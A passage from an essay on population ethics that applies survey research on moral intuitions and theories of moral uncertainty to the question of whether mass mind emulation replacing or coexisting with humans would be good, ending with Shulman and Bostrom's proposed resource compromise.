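The wording may matter too. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better), slightly above the midpoint. Stijn Bruers writes in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* that he has only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality. He expects their answers to depend on which populations they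 can choose between, and thinks they may give less weight to additional happy people when doing so avoids the repugnant conclusion.

### How much suffering can happiness outweigh?

Caviola and colleagues also asked 474 Americans about a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as someone falling in love and the rest as unhappy as someone being tortured. On average, participants said about 76 per cent would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. They may have thought torture was more intense than love. In another experiment, 278 people accepted that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally strong, and the average fell to 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what a total utilitarian would say. The average therefore combines a large group who weigh happiness and suffering equally with others who give suffering more weight.

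People responded much less to differences in intensity than adding up welfare would require. Another 356 Americans used a scale on which mild happiness was +1 and the worst suffering imaginable was −100. If everyone in a world is at one of those two levels, total welfare is positive only when more than 99 per cent of people are happy. On average, participants said 82 per cent had to be happy. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at −1, the total would be positive with only about 1 per cent happy, but participants said 62 per cent had to be.

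The ratio of 2 units for ordinary emulations to −200 for tormented ones is the same as that of +1 to −100, so a person who applied the average answer would accept an em world with 18 per cent of its population in torment. Few people would knowingly endorse that, so participants probably judged mainly by the proportions and paid little attention to the numbers on the scale.

People may demand a much higher ratio of happy to unhappy lives when creating a new world than they accept in an existing one. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Caviola and his co-authors found that people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The Center campaigns to reduce suffering, and it uses the result to argue for caution about settling space.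 An em world would also be created deliberately, so the stricter standard seems more relevant to it than the ratio people accept in an existing world.

### Totals and averages

In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 789 Americans compared pairs of civilisations that differed only in size, one with ten times as many people as the other. A total utilitarian always prefers the larger of two happy civilisations and the smaller of two miserable ones, while an average utilitarian is indifferent. Participants consistently preferred fewer miserable people, but their preference for more happy people weakened as the numbers grew. They favoured 10,000 happy people over 1,000, but 1 billion over 10 billion. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

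Judging by those answers, 8 trillion happy emulations would be far too many. But several participants mentioned crowding, even though the instructions had ruled out overpopulation and offered several planets. Emulations take up little room, so someone who objects only to crowds might not object to them. The instructions also didn't specify whether other human populations existed elsewhere, and someone can want each country to be small without wanting few people overall.

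In later experiments, participants preferred both higher total welfare and higher average welfare. They even favoured adding suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers suffered slightly less than everyone else, because this raised the average. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, their preferences shifted towards the population with the better total.

### How bad is human extinction?

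Schubert and colleagues used a thought experiment of Parfit's to find out why people think extinction is bad. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying.

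Someone who counts only the welfare of existing people should choose the first difference. If each person has 50 units of welfare left, killing 80 per cent of people removes 320 billion units, and killing the rest removes another 80 billion. A species humanist has reason to choose the second, because only the last deaths end the species. A total utilitarian who expects a long and happy future also has reason to choose it. The table shows the percentage who chose the second.

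| Version of the question | British adults | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| It kills zebras instead | 44 | 35 | Not asked |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47 | 29 | Not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50 | 39 | Not asked |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a long, wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

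Without prompting, most people answer as a person-affecting theorist would. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because participants feel strongly for the victims and partly because they forget about the future. The sterility question bears most directly on species humanism, because in it the species ends without anyone being killed. Even then, most participants thought sterilising the first 80 per cent of people mattered more than sterilising the rest. The share of Americans who thought the reverse was higher than when the question involved deaths, but the increase was small enough to be chance.

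The majority view reverses when participants read about a wonderful future, but it is hard to say which value is responsible. Participants read that humanity would be much happier and free of war, which matters to a total utilitarian, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which matters to a humanist about goods. A species humanist would also want this future because the people enjoying it would be human. No participant considered a version in which biological humans died out but emulations had the wonderful future instead. Adding that version would directly test whether the public sides with Hanson or with Caplan about the replacement world.

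Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people between 2022 and 2024 about whether human extinction would be bad and why. About two-thirds of American participants and 70 per cent of Chinese participants called extinction within a century bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Emulations could carry on human progress, so people who care mainly about that might object less to a world where emulations replaced humans than to an empty one, but people who care mainly about the pain of the dying would object to both equally.

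How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends on what they compare it with. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven ordinary concerns, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

People also do not seem to set priorities by multiplying probabilities by stakes, as the calculations for total utilitarian and person-affecting views do. Coleman and colleagues trained some participants in expected value for ten to fifteen minutes and told them to use it, but these participants gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did. In a separate experiment, thinking first about a risk to a city of a million people lowered the median probability at which participants said human extinction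 should become the top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent. It had no detectable effect on how they divided resources.

### Approval of uploading

Whether people would accept the mass-scanning world depends partly on how they feel about uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland. In the studies' original story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's activity to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer.

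Fans of science fiction approved of the scientist's actions more than other people did. People who valued purity highly approved less, as did those who scored high for sexual disgust (for example, at overhearing strangers having sex). Religious participants disapproved more in the American sample, but in Finland this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other moral attitudes. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a later study of 1,007 people, found the least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered.

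None of these traits is part of total utilitarian, person-affecting or humanist values, so some opposition to emulation may come from feelings about bodies and souls that calculating welfare would not change. But the measured traits accounted for only 9 to 32 per cent of the variation in approval in the final analyses, and participants did not find the scientist's actions very disgusting. Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and could not "make heads or tails" of it.

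In the second Finnish study, people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, as one would expect if they saw it as a way to survive. Laakasuo and colleagues add that people who condemn suicide also approved more, and infer that participants did not see uploading as a kind of death. That inference is doubtful, because the paper describes high scores on the suicide scale as approval of suicide. Unless that description is a slip, the people who approved more of uploading were those who approved more of suicide. Participants also read in the story that the scientist wakes up, which settles in advance whether he survives.

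Approval did not clearly differ depending on whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also provides little evidence about species humanism, because the scientist ends up without a human body in all four versions.

### Why popularity does not settle the matter

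Philosophers often support a view by saying that most people share it, and surveys can show that this claim is false. If most people think it is good to add a happy person, defenders of neutrality can no longer present their view as common sense. They can still argue that someone who never exists misses nothing, and whether that argument works doesn't depend on how many people agree with it.

Small changes to a survey question also produce different majorities, as mentioning a wonderful future did in the question about extinction. The people who read about that future may have been better informed, or the description may have swayed them. Choosing between these explanations requires a view about whether the quality of the far future should matter, which the survey was meant to settle.

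In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions reflects a problem with the theory or with the intuitions. The answer probably varies from case to case. Neglect of the future looks like an oversight, and people who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to think that extinction made the greater difference. But grief for the people who die in a catastrophe is not a reasoning error, and someone who does well on such a test can still give that grief too little weight.

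The result would also depend on who answers. Every participant in these studies was a biological human. In the retirement world, nearly everyone would be an emulation descended from an original who was willing to be copied. If polled, most of them would probably favour creating emulations, just as most people today might favour protecting humans, but neither majority would show that its view was right.

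Public opinion matters more directly to whether anyone may impose the transition on everybody else. Häggström's demand for majority support before anyone builds superintelligence could also apply to emulation. A government might therefore have good reason to hold a referendum on mass scanning and respect the result, even if voters were wrong about which world would be better.

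## Deciding when unsure which values are right

A government would have to decide whether to allow emulation long before philosophers agreed about values. Greaves and Ord (2017) note in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that every theory of population ethics that avoids the repugnant conclusion has some other consequence that is hard to accept. They think any honest inquirer will therefore be uncertain.

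Suppose an official is 40 per cent confident in total utilitarianism, 35 per cent in a person-affecting view, and 25 per cent in a species humanism that puts humanity's survival first. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences. If she follows the view she has most credence in, she will choose the replacement world over the no-emulation world, although she is 60 per cent confident that this is a terrible mistake. The rule's verdict also depends on how finely she divides the views. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone with a 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions of it, and 10 per cent in egoism. The rule tells this person to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent.

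She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which here is the no-emulation world. But that rule doesn't account for how much is at stake on each view, so it gives the same answer whether the loss on the less likely view is small or enormous.

### Weighing the stakes by credence

The most widely defended method treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. The official multiplies her gain or loss under each view by her credence in that view, then adds the results.

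Moving from the no-emulation world to the replacement world is a gain of 15,600 billion units under total utilitarianism and a loss of 400 billion under the person-affecting view. If *t* is her credence in total utilitarianism and the rest of her credence is in the person-affecting view, she should choose replacement when *t* × 15,600 is more than (1 − *t*) × 400, that is, when *t* is above 2.5 per cent. With a thousand times as many emulations, the threshold falls to 0.0025 per cent.

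The threshold falls because only 8 billion people have anything to lose on the person-affecting view, while each new emulation adds to the total utilitarian's gain. Greaves and Ord call this effect overpowering, and show that in several kinds of case any credence in the total view above zero is enough if the population is large enough. In one of their examples, people can settle 100,000 planets by accepting a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century, and a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour doing it.

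Whether it is sensible to act on a small credence in the total view depends on how small it is. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But it would be unreasonable to give an unarmed mugger your wallet merely because he keeps raising the enormous reward he promises to deliver with secret powers. Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer's credence in the total view and its close relatives should probably be at least 1 per cent, so an official who acts on a 5 per cent credence resembles the householder. An official who acts on a 0.01 per cent credence, because there would be so many emulations, is closer to someone who gives the mugger the wallet.

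Greaves and Ord also defend their results by pointing out that the total view overrides only mild preferences in their realistic cases. That defence does not apply to the replacement world, where the total view overrides the objection that 8 billion people will die early.

The figure of 2.5 per cent also depends on the official taking only two views seriously. If she instead has 20 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, 20 per cent in a critical-level view that subtracts 5 units from each life, and 60 per cent in the person-affecting view, replacement has an expected gain of 3,120 billion units from the first view, and expected losses of 4,872 billion from the second and 240 billion from the third. The net loss is 1,992 billion, and more emulations would make it larger. Greaves and Ord show that dividing credence among different critical levels has the same effect as placing it all in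 their weighted average, which here is 2.5 units. They expect people in a long human future to live well above any plausible average critical level, but warn that mediocre lives could reverse their conclusions. Emulations with 2 units each would have such lives.

Suffering can have a similar effect. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the emulations in the replacement world have lives worth minus 200 units each, and the official divides her credence between total utilitarianism and a very hard person-affecting view, on which good new lives never compensate for bad ones. The gain on the total view falls to 7,520 billion units and the loss on the other view rises to 8,400 billion, so she needs a credence of 53 per cent in total utilitarianism to choose replacement. A thousand times as many emulations would lower this only to about 50 per cent, because the suffering would increase along with the happiness.

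A humanist view can overpower the others too. If the official thinks there is any chance that human survival is infinitely valuable, and the gains under every other view are finite, the humanist view will determine her choice, however small she thinks that chance is.

### Whether the units match

These calculations subtract one view's units of value from another's, which makes sense only if the units are the same size. Total utilitarians and person-affecting theorists have a natural way to match their units, because they agree on how much it is worth to make an existing person better off. They disagree about whether new people's welfare counts too.

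Other views have less in common. An average utilitarian thinks the replacement world is worse by 48 units of average welfare, but neither theory implies how many units of total welfare this is worth. If one unit of each is worth the same, a loss of 48 is negligible next to a gain of 15,600 billion. If the official multiplies all the average utilitarian's figures by a trillion, the loss becomes 48,000 billion and outweighs the gain when both theories get equal credence. Multiplying the figures doesn't change how an average utilitarian ranks worlds, so her theory gives no reason to prefer either scale. Species humanism raises the same problem, because someone has to decide how many units of welfare the species is worth.

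Some philosophers conclude that comparing stakes across these views is meaningless. If they are right, the official could not weigh those stakes against each other but would still have to choose.

### Putting every view on the same scale

One response is to score the options on the same scale under every view, giving the best available option 1 and the worst 0. If the only options are the replacement world and the no-emulation world, then under each view one scores 1 and the other 0, so the official should follow whichever view has more than half of her credence, regardless of how many emulations there would be.

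Adding options changes the scores. With all four test worlds available, a total utilitarian scores the replacement world 0.97 and the no-emulation world 0, while a person-affecting theorist scores them 0 and 0.83. If a fifth world is added, in which 8 trillion engineered minds with 200 units each replace humanity, the total utilitarian values it so highly that her score for the ordinary replacement world falls to about 0.01.

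| Method | Credence in total utilitarianism needed to prefer replacement to no emulation |
|---|---|
| Shared units | 2.5 per cent |
| Shared units, a thousand times as many emulations | 0.0025 per cent |
| Scores from 0 to 1, these two worlds only | 50 per cent |
| Scores from 0 to 1, all four test worlds | 46 per cent |
| Scores from 0 to 1, with the engineered world added | 99 per cent |

The last two rows show a flaw in this method. Making engineered minds available more than doubles the credence the official needs, even though it makes neither the replacement world nor the no-emulation world any better or worse. She could avoid this by scoring every possible world instead of only the available ones, but nobody knows how to list them all. Some philosophers prefer to equalise how widely each view's scores vary, rather than the distance between best and worst, but this also depends on which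 options they include.

### A parliament of values

Newberry and Ord propose that the official imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates can bargain, trade votes and suggest new options before they vote. The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to negotiate. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so that an option with very little support can't win by luck.

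Suppose 10 delegates are total utilitarians and 90 hold a person-affecting view. If they can choose only between the replacement world and the no-emulation world, replacement loses by 90 votes to 10, although weighing the stakes in shared units would favour it. Someone then proposes an em economy in which each existing person loses 1 unit and 8 trillion emulations are added with 2 units each. The 90 delegates would still prefer no emulations at all. But existing people would lose only 8 billion units in total under this proposal, compared with an expected loss of 40 billion from a 10 per cent chance of the replacement world, so the 90 have good reason to accept it. The total utilitarians would get nearly everything they want.

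A view gets no extra delegates for having more at stake, so the prospect of a huge number of emulations does not let one view dominate the parliament. But the parliament's decisions can be inconsistent when it takes them one at a time. Total utilitarians might gladly support a land reserve for humans in return for a higher limit on copying, but they cannot make that trade if the parliament considers the two questions separately, years apart. Newberry and Ord admit that a single vote on everything would solve this but would be too complicated to be much use.

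Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the votes with a formula. They measure how much each view gains compared with having no deal. With two views, they choose the option that maximises *g₁ᵖ* × *g₂¹⁻ᵖ*, where *g₁* and *g₂* are the gains and *p* is the credence in the first view. When there are only two options, and failing to agree would give each view its worst result, the answer is a lottery. An official with a 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism would give the replacement world a 10 per cent chance, and few people would want to settle the fate of humanity that way.

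The formula works better when a third option scores well on both views. If one option scores 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.7 on both, the formula selects the third whenever credence in the first view is between 30 and 70 per cent.

The result of bargaining depends heavily on what would happen without a deal, which isn't obvious when the bargaining is between views held by one person. If the alternative is the no-emulation world, bargaining can't lead to the replacement world, because the person-affecting side would lose by agreeing to it. But if emulations will arrive whatever anyone decides, as Hanson suspects, that side has much less to bargain with and might have to give something up to get protections it would otherwise have anyway.

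### Almost everything for digital minds, and enough for humans

Shulman and Bostrom offer a compromise that they think most views could rate highly. It would give 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do, and 0.01 per cent to humans. They compare this with giving everything to humans and with giving everything to the digital minds.

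For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may also be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything.

If the economy grew ten thousandfold, a 0.01 per cent share would give humans as much as the whole world now produces. The second figure sounds surprising because the same share of today's economy would leave nearly everyone destitute. If output doubled every month, as in Hanson's book, that growth would take a little over thirteen months. After two years, the share would be worth more than 1,600 times today's economy. People could have excellent medicine, housing and education long before that, and a further ten-thousandfold increase would probably improve their lives much less.

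The division could not apply to every resource separately, because 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, which would put more than 500,000 people on each square kilometre. Humans would need a much larger share of the Earth and a smaller share of everything else. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarians do not care where or when welfare occurs, so the digital minds' share could lie mostly in distant galaxies. This would help little during the brief em era Hanson describes, when emulations and humans share one planet.

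The methods for handling uncertainty give different results for this compromise. Suppose a total utilitarian scores the three policies 0, 1 and 0.9999, someone with ordinary human concerns scores them 1, 0 and 0.9, and failing to agree would give each side its worst result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula then selects the compromise for any credence in total utilitarianism between 10 and 99.99 per cent.

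Humans fare worse when stakes are weighed in shared units. Suppose digital minds could have 16 million billion units of welfare if they received everything. Giving humans a 0.01 per cent share would reduce that by 1,600 billion. If the share gave 8 billion people 60 units each, they would gain 480 billion, and total welfare would fall by 1,120 billion. An official who divides her credence between a person-affecting view and total utilitarianism should then leave humans nothing if her credence in total utilitarianism is above 30 per cent. The threshold would be lower for a larger population of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty lead to spending everything on super-beneficiaries, but find it more plausible to set something aside for existing people.

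The exact share is open to negotiation. Bostrom and Shulman list several minimums for humanity, though the more generous ones have weaker support. The lowest is that everyone should have a fantastically good life. A higher one is that each person should get a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which comes to 0.0008 per cent for 8 billion people. The highest is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent.

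Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a method that could start humans off with even more. It gives a representative of each view resources in proportion to one's credence in that view, and the representatives then bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, write that philanthropists already use something like a proportional split to distribute billions of dollars. An official with a 20 per cent credence in views that favour humans would give those views' representatives 20 per cent of all resources. The representatives could do without most of it, and security would be the most useful thing to ask for in exchange.

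### People who want humans in charge

The estimate of 90 per cent assumes that people mainly want good lives for themselves and their families. A share of 0.01 per cent, or even 10 per cent, would not satisfy those who complained to Hanson that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom discuss, argues that humans have reason to oppose creating beings with stronger claims than their own. On the scale from 0 to 1, someone who agrees might score the compromise 0.1 instead of 0.9, or 0 if they consider human control essential. At a score of 0.1, an official weighing this view against total utilitarianism would prefer the compromise to giving humans everything only if her credence in total utilitarianism was above 47 per cent, compared with 9 per cent at a score of 0.9.

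Species humanists who want only a secure and flourishing human population can accept it much more easily. Humanists about goods would also want to know how the digital minds spend their time, because those minds would have nearly all the resources and live nearly all the lives.

### Guarantees that last

A settlement that looks fair in advance may look unfair to the majority who later have to pay for it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a basic income paid equally to humans and fast-multiplying digital minds would fall below what a human needs to survive. If officials instead paid whoever would benefit most, they would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. With equal votes, the digital minds could also change the property laws.

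Even a fairly reliable guarantee might not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman argue that small risks of upheaval add up quickly at digital speed, the same problem Caplan found in Hanson's forecast. They conclude that humans would need an extremely stable peace.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", artificial agents built to enforce an agreement permanently. The weaker party could design the bot and the stronger party inspect it, so that the stronger party could not hide a trap in it. This works only if the weaker party can build a bot capable of enforcing the agreement. The same technology could also make a tyranny permanent, and Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early.

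Another safeguard would be to create mostly digital minds that want to keep the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's loyalties, and reply that programmers who build a mind from scratch have to give it some preferences. This reply does not apply to emulations, because a faithful emulation already has the preferences of the person scanned. Engineers who made it loyal to humans would be altering somebody's character. Scanning people who already support the agreement would be less objectionable, though their emulations might change their minds after a few centuries of subjective time.

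Limits on copying would also help. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies, or post a bond to cover their needs. They test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans who could reproduce as easily. If people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, most societies would probably restrict reproduction. They also compare protecting humans to the support societies already give minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

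### When the digital lives are not good

The compromise gives digital minds nearly everything because they are assumed to turn resources into very good lives. If the lives of Hanson's emulations were on average slightly bad, a total utilitarian would want them to have no resources, and she and the person-affecting theorist would both prefer the world without emulations. Giving humans a small, secure share would still protect them, but it would do nothing for the emulations.

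Shulman and Bostrom want any agreement to include measures to prevent the creation of extremely bad lives, even if these leave humans somewhat worse off. They add that society would have to regulate the creation of digital minds and be able to inspect privately owned computers, because owners could otherwise create and mistreat minds in secret.

Average utilitarians and critical-level theorists would not welcome the new minds if their lives were only slightly good. If the 8 trillion new minds had 200 units each, both groups would join total utilitarians in welcoming them, because the average would be almost 200 and each new life would be far above a critical level of 5. A government that wanted broad agreement would therefore have to protect its human citizens and also prevent competition from pushing emulations' lives down towards the neutral level.
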